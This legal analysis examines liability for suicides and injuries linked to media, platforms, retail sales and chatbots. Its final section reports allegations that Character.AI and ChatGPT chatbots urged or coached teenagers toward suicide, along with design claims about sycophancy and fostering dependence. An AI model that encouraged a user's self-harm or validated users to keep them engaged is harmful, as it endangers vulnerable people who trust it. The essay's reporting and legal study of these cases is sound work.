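Sims's *Tort Liability for Physical Injuries Allegedly Resulting from Media Speech* divides the leading cases into instruction, exhortation and inspiration. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned instruction, while the Paducah families' claims concerned inspiration, which leaves most of the decision to the person inspired.

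In 1993 James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. According to MTSU's *Hit Man Manual*, Horn's former husband expected to inherit the $2 million that the boy had received for earlier injuries, so he hired Perry. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, Paladin Press's manual for contract killers, and followed its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

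The trial judge applied the incitement test and dismissed the suit. According to RCFP, a press-freedom organization, he reasoned that Perry had killed a year after buying the book and that nothing in it commanded anyone to kill immediately. That conclusion is hard to fault under the wording of *Brandenburg*.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, reversed because it thought a different rule applied. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints the central passages of its opinion. The judges distinguished advocating a crime in the abstract, which the Constitution protects, from helping someone commit one. Criminals can be punished for a conspiracy even if they formed it in words, and other courts had upheld charges against people who published instructions for making illegal drugs. The judges considered detailed, practical instructions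 for murder to be the same kind of assistance.

This reasoning depended on Paladin's intent. The company had formally conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and knew they would. The court accepted that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that a reader might misuse its information. It also relied on intent to reassure broadcasters worried about copycat crimes, since someone who depicts a murder in a film almost never intends to help a viewer commit one.

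The ruling concerned only free speech. A claim for aiding and abetting does not depend on a duty of care, and the court did not decide whether Perry would have killed anyone without the book. That question never went to trial, because Paladin's insurer settled and the company agreed to stop selling the book. In 2001 the victims of an attempted contract killing sued Paladin in Oregon. Paladin did not concede intent in that case, but MTSU notes that the court let the claims proceed because the book's content and marketing showed what the publisher intended.

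*Rice* is therefore less useful to a family suing a chatbot company than its result suggests. A company that builds a general-purpose chatbot does not ordinarily want its users to kill anyone. If the user died by suicide, the family faces a further obstacle, because suicide is no longer a crime in the United States. The family would have to show that the company assisted in some other offense, such as aiding a suicide, and under *McCollum* that offense requires an intent that the person die.

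### Calls and texts to one person

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a 17-year-old directed her words at one person whose state of mind she knew very well, whereas songs and books reach thousands of strangers.

Michelle Carter and Conrad Roy met in 2012 and kept up a relationship mostly by text and phone. Roy was depressed and had attempted suicide several times, each time abandoning the attempt or seeking rescue. Carter at first urged him to get help, and in June 2014 she suggested that he join her at a hospital where she was going for treatment, but he refused. Over the following weeks she helped him plan his death, assured him that his family would accept it, and scolded him for putting it off. On July 12 Roy, who was 18, began an attempt during a series of calls with her, became frightened and stopped. Carter later texted a friend that she had told him to go back. He went back and died. Carter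 did not alert emergency services or his family while there was still time to help him.

Prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct that causes a death. The Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, refused to dismiss the charge in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2016). Carter then chose a trial without a jury, and a judge convicted her. The Supreme Judicial Court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019).

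Carter argued that words alone, from someone who was not present, could not amount to manslaughter. The court answered that words can "overcome a person's willpower to live" and so cause a suicide. It saw good reason to think that her coercive words had overwhelmed whatever willpower Roy had left, and that he would not have gone back without her pressure and instructions. The court therefore reasoned that her words had defeated his will, not that his will was irrelevant to causation.

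The trial judge found that Carter's conduct between June 30 and July 12 was reckless but did not cause Roy's death. He found that she caused it after Roy had stopped his attempt, by telling him to go back and then failing to help him. Roy's behavior made this finding easier to support than most findings about suicide. He had abandoned every earlier attempt and had just begun to abandon this one, which was unusually good evidence of what he would have done without her.

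The evidence that Carter gave the instruction was weaker. Nobody recorded the calls, so the prosecution relied on a text she sent to a friend two months later. The court thought that other evidence, including her earlier messages and the phone records, sufficiently supported that text.

It is less clear how much pressure the law requires. In explaining his verdict, the trial judge did not expressly find that Carter's words were coercive, and the court affirmed anyway. Roy understood Carter's instruction and followed it, so he presumably had the "moderately intelligent power of choice" that broke the causal chain in the same court's 1903 railroad decision. The two cases are easier to reconcile on Hart and Honoré's account, since the railroad had given the injured man no reason to die, while Carter influenced Roy's decision.

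Carter also argued that the First Amendment protected her speech. The court rejected this argument in both decisions, holding that the Constitution does not protect reckless speech with a direct causal link to a particular person's suicide. It did not require proof that she had intended his death. Courts outside Massachusetts need not follow these decisions. The case also involved someone pressuring one vulnerable person she knew, which is very different from publishing a song.

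In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, while a family suing for damages has to show only that it is more likely than not. Carter's conviction also required recklessness, but carelessness is enough for negligence. A civil jury in many states can divide responsibility, whereas a criminal court must convict or acquit. The trial judge's finding about the earlier texts would therefore not settle a civil claim over them. A jury might find that they were probably a substantial factor in Roy's death, even if it had some doubt and believed that his illness contributed more.

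Civil law can also require the family to prove less about the victim's will. Under *Tate*, a family suing over deliberate cruelty need not prove that the distress overcame the victim's power of choice. But defendants who were merely careless could still argue that they owed the victim no duty, an argument unavailable to Carter, who had personally told Roy to go back.

### From content to design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, gives internet companies another defense. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. A family that sues a service over a death they blame on a stranger's post will usually lose on this defense before the court considers causation. Claimants have therefore increasingly sued over how an app works instead of what people say on it.

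The approach succeeded at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). In 2017 two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the phone's speed over a photo or video. The parents of two of the three alleged that many users believed they would earn a reward for recording a speed above 100, and that Snap knew its filter was encouraging dangerous driving.

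The trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230. The appeals court reversed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as the publisher of anyone's message. Snap could have removed the filter or changed its incentives without monitoring posts. The appeals court ruled only on immunity and declined to decide Snap's other argument, that the parents' complaint did not adequately explain how the filter had caused the crash.

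The same filter came before the Supreme Court of Georgia in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022). Wentworth Maynard and his wife alleged that a young woman was using it at more than 100 miles an hour when she crashed into their car and severely injured him. The court rejected a lower appeals court's ruling that Snap owed no duty to protect other people from a driver who deliberately misused its product. It held that a manufacturer choosing among possible designs must take reasonable care to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, which can include risks from a user's deliberate and unlawful behavior. It left proximate cause to the lower court.

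The two rulings removed obstacles that had often ended such cases early, but neither held that the filter caused a crash. They also brought the law on apps close to *Weirum*. KHJ and Snap had each allegedly turned fast driving into a game, and each could have offered the entertainment without the fast driving.

The distinction between content and design is easy to draw for a filter that shows a number, but harder for a chatbot. A company may design a chatbot to remember personal details, keep conversations going or agree with its users, but these choices affect a user mainly through the words he reads. A defendant can argue, as the companies did in *Meow Media*, that the family is really complaining about ideas. The family can reply that no outside author supplied the words, and that the company chose the features that produced them. Judges must also decide whether a chatbot's output is speech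 at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early chatbot suit, a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that it is.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the design theory to social media. The claimant, a young woman, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay and endlessly scrolling feeds. Because of Section 230, the judge told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

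In March the jurors found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube had each been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. They awarded $3 million in compensation, with 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube, and another $3 million to punish the companies.

Meta had pointed to the young woman's difficult home life. Under California's substantial-factor test, jurors could believe her family troubles had harmed her and still find that the apps had contributed.

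Her repeated decisions to open the apps did not prevent a verdict in her favor either. She had started using them as a child, and small children do not meet Hart and Honoré's conditions for a voluntary act. She also claimed that the design had made it hard to stop, so the use that harmed her was the risk she blamed the companies for creating. The reasoning resembles that in *Hunt*, the hospital case. A suicide or a killing would be a harder case because the jury would have to connect the design to a further, much more unusual act.

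In June, the trial judge rejected the companies' post-trial motions (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026) and refused to overturn the award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict does not bind other courts, but a published appellate decision on whether a jury can separate an app's design from its content would bind trial judges throughout California.

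## Some courts give up the automatic rule on suicide, 1999 to 2026

Courts that have moved away from the suicide rule have mostly given one of two reasons. Some have held that a defendant who had a duty to guard against suicide cannot use the suicide as a defense. Others have held that the person who died did not choose freely enough to relieve the defendant of liability. The House of Lords relied on duty in a 1999 case about a prisoner, and on the lack of a free choice in a 2008 case about an injured worker.

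### A prisoner and an injured worker

Martin Lynch killed himself in a police cell. According to a digest of *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis v Reeves*, the police knew he was at risk, and their Commissioner accepted that they had breached their duty of care but denied that the breach had caused the death. He argued that Lynch's act was a new intervening cause and that Lynch had consented to the harm.

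The House of Lords rejected both defenses in *Reeves v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*. Lord Hoffmann's main reason was that once the law had imposed a duty to prevent a prisoner's suicide, it was "self-contradictory" to say that a breach could not have caused the death because the prisoner had killed himself. The Washington judges in *Hunt* had made the same point about a hospital in 1971. Lord Hobhouse dissented because he thought a voluntary suicide should be an exception.

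The duty remained narrow. Hoffmann wrote that a duty to protect "a person of full understanding" from himself is "very rare indeed", and Lord Hope added that people are generally entitled to act as they please, even if it kills them. A family can therefore rely on this reasoning only if it first establishes a duty, which Kenneth Nally's parents could not do.

The Independent's *Wednesday Law Report* (1999) records that the judges also held Lynch 50% responsible for his own death, which halved the damages. Hoffmann explained that holding Lynch fully responsible would have amounted to saying that the police owed him no duty. He admitted that the policies in tort law are not all consistent with each other. The compromise is itself inconsistent, because it reduces the damages for the same act that the police were supposed to prevent. It still gave the family far more than the suicide rule would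 have.

In *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008), the employer did not have Corr in its custody and had not been told to watch him. Corr had suffered a severe head injury at work. He developed post-traumatic stress, became more and more depressed, and killed himself six years after the injury. Irwin Mitchell's *Widow wins compensation ruling* reports that the company admitted liability for the accident but not for the suicide. All five judges ruled for his widow, Eileen.

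Lord Bingham reasoned that Corr had not made a "voluntary, informed decision" as an adult of sound mind, because the company's wrong had caused a severe depressive illness that impaired his judgment about his future. According to Thompsons' *House of Lords held that death by suicide caused by employers*, Corr was not insane, and his widow had to show that depression was foreseeable but not that suicide was. Under the old American exceptions, she would have needed evidence of delirium or an uncontrollable impulse.

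The court did not reduce her damages for any fault of his. Oliphant (2008), in *Corr v IBC [2008] UKHL 13*, noted that the judges disagreed on this issue, and according to Thompsons some of them thought a deduction might be right in other cases of depression after an accident. It is hard to see how large the deduction could fairly be, since a person is less to blame for the decision to die the more an illness explains it.

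### Long's case against the rule

American courts were slower to change. Long (2019), in *Abolishing the Suicide Rule*, argued that they should largely stop giving suicide special treatment and apply ordinary tort principles. Suicide was killing more than 40,000 Americans a year. Long thought the law reflected society's conflicting attitudes toward suicide. Many people associated it with mental illness, which carried a stigma, and many considered it immoral on religious grounds. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, praised the article for tracing the historical, religious and sociological motives behind the doctrine.

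A rule can have a bad history and still serve a useful purpose. The judges in *Arsnow* worried that liability for a suicide would have no clear stopping point. But courts face the same worry in other negligence cases, where they usually limit the duty of care or require better proof of causation. Long's history is most persuasive as a challenge to the rule's defenders to explain why suicide needs an automatic bar when those limits are available.

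### A Nevada doctor

The Supreme Court of Nevada considered the rule for the first time in a malpractice case, *Bourne v. Valdes* (opinion reproduced on FindLaw). In 2015 Dr. Zidrieck Valdes diagnosed David Bourne with chronic anxiety, major depression and back pain, and prescribed an opioid and the sedative Klonopin. In May 2019 he took Bourne off Klonopin because new federal guidance advised against combining the two kinds of drug. Bourne's wife later overheard him tell Valdes that he had withdrawal symptoms. Valdes referred Bourne to a residential drug treatment center, but Bourne refused to go.

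In August Bourne reported unbearable stress at work, and Valdes gave him an emergency half-dose. According to the medical notes, Bourne said at later visits that his new medication was helping and that he had no thoughts of suicide. He killed himself in November and left a note blaming the doctor for stopping the drug without tapering it.

Bourne's wife and child sued. Their medical expert criticized Valdes for combining the drugs and for stopping one abruptly, and thought his actions had contributed to the suicide. The judge ended the case before trial. He accepted that most states follow the suicide rule and reasoned that Valdes could not have stopped Bourne because he had no custody or control of him.

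The Supreme Court of Nevada reversed, holding that a doctor owes a patient reasonable care whether or not the patient is in custody. A negligent doctor may be liable if the suicide is a foreseeable consequence of the negligence, but an unforeseeable suicide is a superseding cause. The ruling covers only medical malpractice. Valdes could still win, because his notes gave little sign of danger and Bourne's wife had told the police she did not know her husband was suicidal.

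A dissenting justice wanted Nevada to adopt the suicide rule with its established exceptions. The dissent began with a dictionary definition of suicide as ending one's life "voluntarily and intentionally", but that definition cannot settle whether a depressed patient's decision should relieve his doctor of liability. The dissent's points about the evidence were stronger. Six months had passed between the medication change and the death, Bourne's job had caused him great stress, and he had been taking a sedative that Valdes had not prescribed and did not know about. Those facts might well persuade a jury that the doctor did not cause the death, without any special rule.

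The court first issued an opinion on November 27, 2024, but withdrew it after agreeing to reconsider the case with all its justices. The present opinion, issued on June 12, 2025, is the only one with legal force.

### The sales on Amazon

The largest change so far came in Washington, whose courts had decided *Arsnow* and *Orcutt*. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after buying a toxic chemical from Amazon. Justice Whitener set out their families' allegations in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026).

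According to the families, the chemical has no household use at the purity Amazon sold. They alleged that Amazon knew by 2018 that young people were buying it to kill themselves, and later heard from bereaved parents, Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). eBay and Etsy had removed it by 2020. One of Amazon's suppliers withdrew its brand immediately after the FDA wrote to it in March 2021, two months before the 17-year-old died. Amazon allegedly kept selling other brands without checking buyers' ages, although it complied with restrictions on such sales abroad.

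The families also objected to how Amazon promoted the chemical. They alleged that its recommendation algorithm showed people who viewed the chemical other products that would help them use it to die, including a suicide manual, and that Amazon emailed them reminders advertising these products. They also alleged that Amazon's search box suggested adding the word "suicide" to the chemical's name, and that Amazon deleted reviews in which grieving relatives warned other customers. These allegations made it harder for Amazon to present the case as merely a failure to protect its customers from themselves.

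The trial judge refused to dismiss the suits, but a state appeals court reversed in 2024. It agreed that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care, but read *Arsnow* to let the families recover only if Amazon had a special relationship with the people who died or had negligently caused them to lose control of their conduct. The families could show neither. The court relied on a 1996 decision that called suicide a "voluntary willful choice". The law firm Dechert (2024) noted that the judges found the algorithm's recommendations jarring but concluded they were not a misrepresentation under existing law.

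### The reversal

On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the suits. Justice Whitener wrote the opinion for five of the eight justices who took part, with Stephens, Johnson, Madsen and Yu joining.

The majority held that the old rule "does not control here", but it did not overrule *Arsnow*. It also held that suicide is not, as a matter of law, a superseding cause that bars these claims under the state's product liability act. The act makes a seller liable for negligence but does not define negligence or proximate cause, so the court turned to the common law. Amazon argued that only the common law as it stood before the act passed in 1981 could apply. The majority disagreed and added that *Arsnow* would not help Amazon even if that were so.

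The court relied on *Hunt*, which had distinguished *Arsnow* because the hospital knew about the risk of self-harm before it was careless. The families alleged that Amazon also knew of the risk before it made the sales. A driver who carelessly injures someone without knowing of such a risk could therefore still cite *Arsnow* if that person later kills himself.

The comparison with *Hunt* is imperfect because the hospital knew that a particular patient was in danger and had him locked in its ward. Amazon allegedly knew that some buyers of the chemical were suicidal, but the families did not need to show that anyone at the company had identified these four. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) describes an argument that could narrow this difference. The privacy organization had told the court that Amazon's extensive tracking of its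 customers contradicted its claim that it could not tell when vulnerable people were looking at such products. Proving this would require evidence of what the data revealed.

Knowledge of the individual may also matter less when the defendant supplies the danger. The taxi driver in *Snell* did not know which teenager would take his cab. The Washington majority relied on the ordinary duty to avoid the foreseeable consequences of one's own acts, and left a jury to decide whether suicide was a foreseeable consequence of the sales.

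Amazon argued that a seller has no duty to protect buyers from an obvious or known danger, and that the law had long imposed no liability for selling a non-defective product just because people might misuse it. It also saw no principled way to decide how much misuse should require a retailer to stop selling a product. Amazon warned that a retailer might risk liability if it kept selling a product after hearing of a single incident, and that jurors would in effect decide which products stores may sell.

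The majority replied that Amazon was exaggerating the effect of denying a motion to dismiss. The buyer's misuse did not remove Amazon's duty, but Amazon could still raise that misuse as a defense later. This reasoning let the suits proceed but left the hardest part of the objection for later. Many ordinary household products can be used in a suicide, and a retailer cannot tell from a test based only on foreseeability when it must stop selling one. The alleged facts suggest some limits, though the majority did not make any of them a requirement: the chemical had no household use, Amazon had received repeated warnings, and it had promoted the chemical alongside products that made it more dangerous.

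Justice González agreed with much of the majority opinion but thought that, if the families proved their allegations, jurors could find that Amazon had acted recklessly or intentionally, not just negligently. He wrote that algorithms are "not neutral", since Amazon had created its own to sell more products. He saw no difference between recommending these products together online and putting them next to each other on a shelf.

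The shelf comparison is a good answer to a company that blames its software for its own sales practices, but it does less to establish intent. An employee who arranges a shelf can see what he is putting together, whereas an algorithm may combine products because earlier customers bought them together. To prove intent, the families would need evidence that people at Amazon knew about the recommendations and chose to keep them.

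### Suicide and duress

Justice Mungia wanted to overturn the suicide rule itself. He argued that suicide is not voluntary in the legal sense and that comparative fault had removed the rule's basis. Only Justice Gordon McCloud joined him, with reservations.

Mungia compared the choice to die by suicide to other decisions people make under pressure. Courts do not treat a guilty plea as voluntary if mental coercion overcame the defendant's will. A man who is given painful electric shocks until he signs a confession has a choice, but nobody would call it voluntary. Mungia thought suicidal people are in a similar position because they are in more pain than they believe they can cope with and see no other way out. He cited research that many people realize immediately after an attempt that they do not want to die. The families alleged that all four of the dead had sought help or otherwise shown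 that they wanted to survive.

In the plea and confession examples, another person applies the pressure to get what he wants. Amazon did not cause its customers' pain, so the comparison does not explain why the company should be held responsible. The argument also seems too broad, since it implies that a patient in agony who agrees to a risky operation because he sees no alternative has not consented. Mungia's reasoning fits *Tate* better, because the defendants there had allegedly caused the distress on purpose.

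His argument would be stronger if it relied on mental illness instead of duress. On Hart and Honoré's account, a mental disturbance can make an act less than voluntary, regardless of who caused the disturbance. Lord Bingham reasoned similarly about Corr. Depression can make someone wrongly believe that his situation is hopeless, while the patient who agrees to surgery may understand his situation fully. But the family would then need evidence about the particular person.

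Assisted dying is a harder problem for Mungia. Washington allows some terminally ill adults to end their lives with prescribed medication, and he mentioned this law in a footnote as an exception to society's efforts to prevent suicide. The law requires a voluntary request, yet many people who make one are suffering and see no acceptable alternative, which is what he thought made suicide involuntary. He could reasonably reply that the law's safeguards help to identify people who are choosing freely. But he would then be conceding that someone can voluntarily choose to die to escape suffering. An adult who made the same choice with a clear mind but outside the legal procedure might also have chosen freely.

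Gordon McCloud avoided this difficulty. She agreed that the court should abandon the old rule but did not want to replace "one legal rule applicable to all suicides" with another. In her view, suicide is not *necessarily* voluntary or a superseding cause, so a jury should decide in each case.

Her approach is more convincing than Mungia's, although it would bring back some of the conflicting medical evidence that troubled the New York judges in *Fuller*. It also does not settle whether a voluntary suicide should protect a seller who knew that customers were buying his product to die. Under the reasoning in *Hunt*, the suicide should not protect him, because it is the risk that made the sales careless. The main dispute would then be whether the seller owed a duty to a competent adult who had decided to die. Lord Hoffmann thought such duties very rare, but he was discussing a duty to protect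 people from themselves, not the sale of the means of suicide.

### Fault and the old bar to recovery

Washington's legislature adopted comparative fault in 1973. The statute now covers suits over a death, and applies even to fault that was once a complete defense. Mungia thought the suicide rule was left over from the older system and conflicted with the statute. This argument does not require any theory of free choice. He also noted that the state's highest court had held in 2010 that a jailer was not immune from liability for an inmate's suicide.

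He called the rule harmful as well as outdated. A Tennessee court in 1965 and an Ohio court in 1994 had used it to dismiss suits over people who killed themselves after repeated abuse. He wrote that terms such as "frenzy" and "uncontrollable impulse" have no basis in modern medicine and, citing Long, that they add to the stigma of mental illness.

The statute does not fully abolish the rule on its own. A claimant must still prove proximate cause, and some states with comparative fault, such as Connecticut, still treat certain deliberate acts as superseding causes.

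Mungia's two arguments are also in some tension. He would let jurors decide whether the dead person's decision was also a cause of the death and divide the fault on that basis. But if that person acted under duress, it is unclear what fault jurors could assign to him. The House of Lords faced the same difficulty and assigned half the responsibility to Lynch but none to Corr.

### The federal case and the remaining states

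The Washington ruling soon revived a federal suit that a judge in Seattle had dismissed in June 2023. The families of Ethan McCarthy and Kristine Jónsson had sued Amazon over sales of the same chemical. Techdirt's *Court Rejects Attempt To Blame Amazon For The Purchase Of Product* quotes the judge's conclusion that a lack of further warnings had not proximately caused the deaths. The article argues that more warnings would only have confirmed why the two had wanted the chemical. Goldman's *Amazon Isn’t Liable for Selling Suicide “Kits”* also supports the dismissal, connecting it to the principle, from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision on Twitter and ISIS, that being open for business does not automatically make a company liable for misuse.

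The federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case in December 2024 but waited for the state court to rule. It then applied *Scott* and reversed in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), decided on March 12. It held that, on the alleged facts, the two buyers' purpose in buying the chemical did not break the chain of causation. It also concluded that Washington law does not require a family to prove that a product was defective before suing its seller for negligence.

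The judges viewed the missing warnings differently and left a jury to decide whether a warning that the chemical also causes great pain might have dissuaded Jónsson. The families alleged that she had carefully ruled out other ways to die because she thought they would be too painful. The families would still have to persuade the jurors that she would have read the warning and changed her mind.

The Ninth Circuit did not revive the claim that Amazon intentionally concealed information by removing customer reviews. The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred that claim, and the families did not challenge the ruling. In *Scott*, González had written that removing such information could make a seller liable, but he did not discuss Section 230. The Ninth Circuit expressed no view on whether the surviving claims would succeed, and its decision is not binding precedent.

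C.A. Goldberg's *Victory 9th Circuit rules that Amazon owes a duty* (2026) reports that the firm has brought ten suits against Amazon on behalf of the families of 29 people. Amazon disagreed with the Washington ruling. Its spokesperson told Courthouse News that the chemical is not meant for direct consumption and that, "like many products, it can be misused".

The law elsewhere remains divided. In the Nevada case, Valdes called the suicide rule nearly universal, while Bourne's family denied that most states had adopted it. A simple count of states would mislead, because the decisions that the Nevada and Washington justices cite concern different kinds of defendant.

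| State | Position on suicide and negligence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | No automatic bar for a seller who allegedly knew of the risk; *Arsnow* not overruled | 2026 |
| Nevada | No automatic bar in medical malpractice | 2025 |
| Connecticut | A physician may be liable if he knew or should have known of the risk | 1997 |
| Tennessee | In a malpractice case, the main issue was whether the suicide was foreseeable | 1998 |
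| Oklahoma | A psychiatrist may be liable in some circumstances | 1973 |
| Mississippi | The family must generally prove an intentional act that led to an irresistible impulse; exception for custody or control | 2014 |
| Arizona | An appeals court applied the rule to a child's suicide | 2013 |

The Nevada majority cited Mississippi's decision to support letting malpractice claims proceed, but the sentence it quoted requires an intentional act, which would defeat most such claims. The other malpractice decisions help families more, but they involve doctors, who already owe their patients a duty of care. Washington went further by allowing a claim against a retailer that had never dealt with its customers in person.

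## Lawsuits over suicides after conversations with chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Amazon may have known very little about the people who bought the chemical, but a chatbot company can hold months of a user's messages, sometimes including those sent on the day the user died. Such messages are central to a series of lawsuits that began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

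### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people message chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Garcia sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations and took them as true because the defendants had moved to dismiss the case.

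Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and over. According to his mother, he was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

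In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he could come home right then, and it urged him to do so. He killed himself moments later.

The phrase "come home" could be part of a romance or an invitation to die. Sewell had earlier told the character that he would keep living and keep trying to get back to her, which favors the romantic reading. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks Sewell arguably took the replies as encouragement to kill himself. Causation depends on how Sewell understood the words, and his other messages are probably the best evidence of that.

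### A duty based on releasing the app

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. In Florida, a person who takes custody and control of someone can assume a duty to prevent that person's suicide. Garcia conceded that nobody at the companies had physical custody of her son. She relied instead on Character Technologies' control over the chatbot, but Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this argument.

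Conway found a duty on a different ground. The Florida Supreme Court had held in 1992 that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", and a later decision added that the person must be in a position to control the risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers. Google had cited its safety policies when it refused to release an earlier chatbot that the founders had worked on, and some Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to text from such a program. Conway concluded that releasing Character.AI to the public had created a foreseeable risk, so the defendants had a duty to reduce it or take precautions against it.

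The California court had reasoned in much the same way about the radio contest in *Weirum*. Kenneth Nally's parents lost in California because they were complaining about a failure to help, and this approach also avoids that problem.

Conway described the risk only as a risk of harm, which weakens her reasoning. Almost any popular product creates some foreseeable risk of harm, so a company cannot learn from this description what it has to do. The description also leaves the scope of the risk open. If releasing the app was careless because children might become dependent on it, jurors would still have to decide whether suicide is one of the harms that make such dependence dangerous.

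### What the order left open on causation

Conway did not discuss whether Sewell's suicide was a superseding cause. She addressed suicide only as a question of duty, and proximate cause only under the claim that the defendants had failed to warn of the app's dangers.

Under Florida law, a missing warning is not the proximate cause of an injury if the claimant never read the existing warnings or already knew of the danger. The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged a habit of reading such warnings or of monitoring her son's use of technology. Conway knew of no authority for that requirement. Garcia had alleged that if she had known about the dangers, she would have kept Sewell off the app and been able to seek more help for him, and Conway accepted that allegation.

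This theory depends on what Garcia would have done if warned. If she would have kept her son, Sewell, off the app, a warning could have saved him no matter how freely he chose to die, so she would not need to prove what was in his mind to establish cause in fact. She would need to prove that a warning would have reached her, which Goldman doubts because Sewell was the one using the app.

Elsewhere in the order, Conway wrote that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. That connects the design to the conversations, but a jury would also have had to connect the conversations to the death. The order therefore supports a family trying to establish a duty in Florida, but it gives much less support to an argument that a user's suicide does not break the causal chain.

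Garcia permanently lost one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway held that in Florida such a claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and that the defendants' conduct had in any case been directed at Sewell, not his mother. The California judges in *Tate* had been much more receptive to claims of deliberate cruelty.

### Design, words and suppliers

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for her claims about ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and the chatbots' human mannerisms, such as stuttering to show nerves. Conway relied in part on a Florida trial court's ruling that Lyft's app was a product in a suit alleging that it had distracted a driver, who then hit someone.

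Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about the mannerisms, since a chatbot's stutter is made of words. He is less convincing about age checks, which a company could add without changing what the characters write. The distinction also complicates causation. If the family can recover only for the design, the jurors must decide whether Sewell died because of features such as these or because of what the characters wrote, even though he experienced both at once.

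The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive a chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the words were speech. She reasoned that speech has to express something, drawing on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to an AI tool.

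Goldman replies that stringing words together is speech, and that the real uncertainty is about who is speaking. His objection is strong, particularly since Conway had accepted that listeners have their own rights, and a reader can learn from a text whatever produced it. But a ruling that the output is speech would not necessarily have ended the case, since Michelle Carter's free-speech defense failed.

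Google argued that it had not made or distributed Character.AI. Conway let the claims against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app, knew the app was defective, and had supplied computing services suited to Character.AI's needs. Conway contrasted these services with Twitter's, which had been open to everyone, including ISIS. Goldman worries that any company that supplies a language model for someone else's product could now be strictly liable for harm that follows. Such a supplier could at least argue that another company's decisions about how to build the app also came between its own conduct and the death.

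Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its developer, OpenAI, in San Francisco in August 2025. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents allege that the chatbot coached their son to kill himself.

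Lawyers for seven other claimants later summarized the design claims that their suits share with the Raines'. Their petition accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and that several features encouraged users to depend on it:

- a memory that stored intimate personal details
- mannerisms that imitated human empathy
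- sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and validate a user whatever the merits
- a tendency to keep conversations going
- constant availability, which could replace other people in a user's life

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's position that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to PC Gamer, the company also blamed his misuse of the product, because its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

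The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He accused OpenAI of blaming everyone else, including a boy who had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, Claims Journal, 2025).

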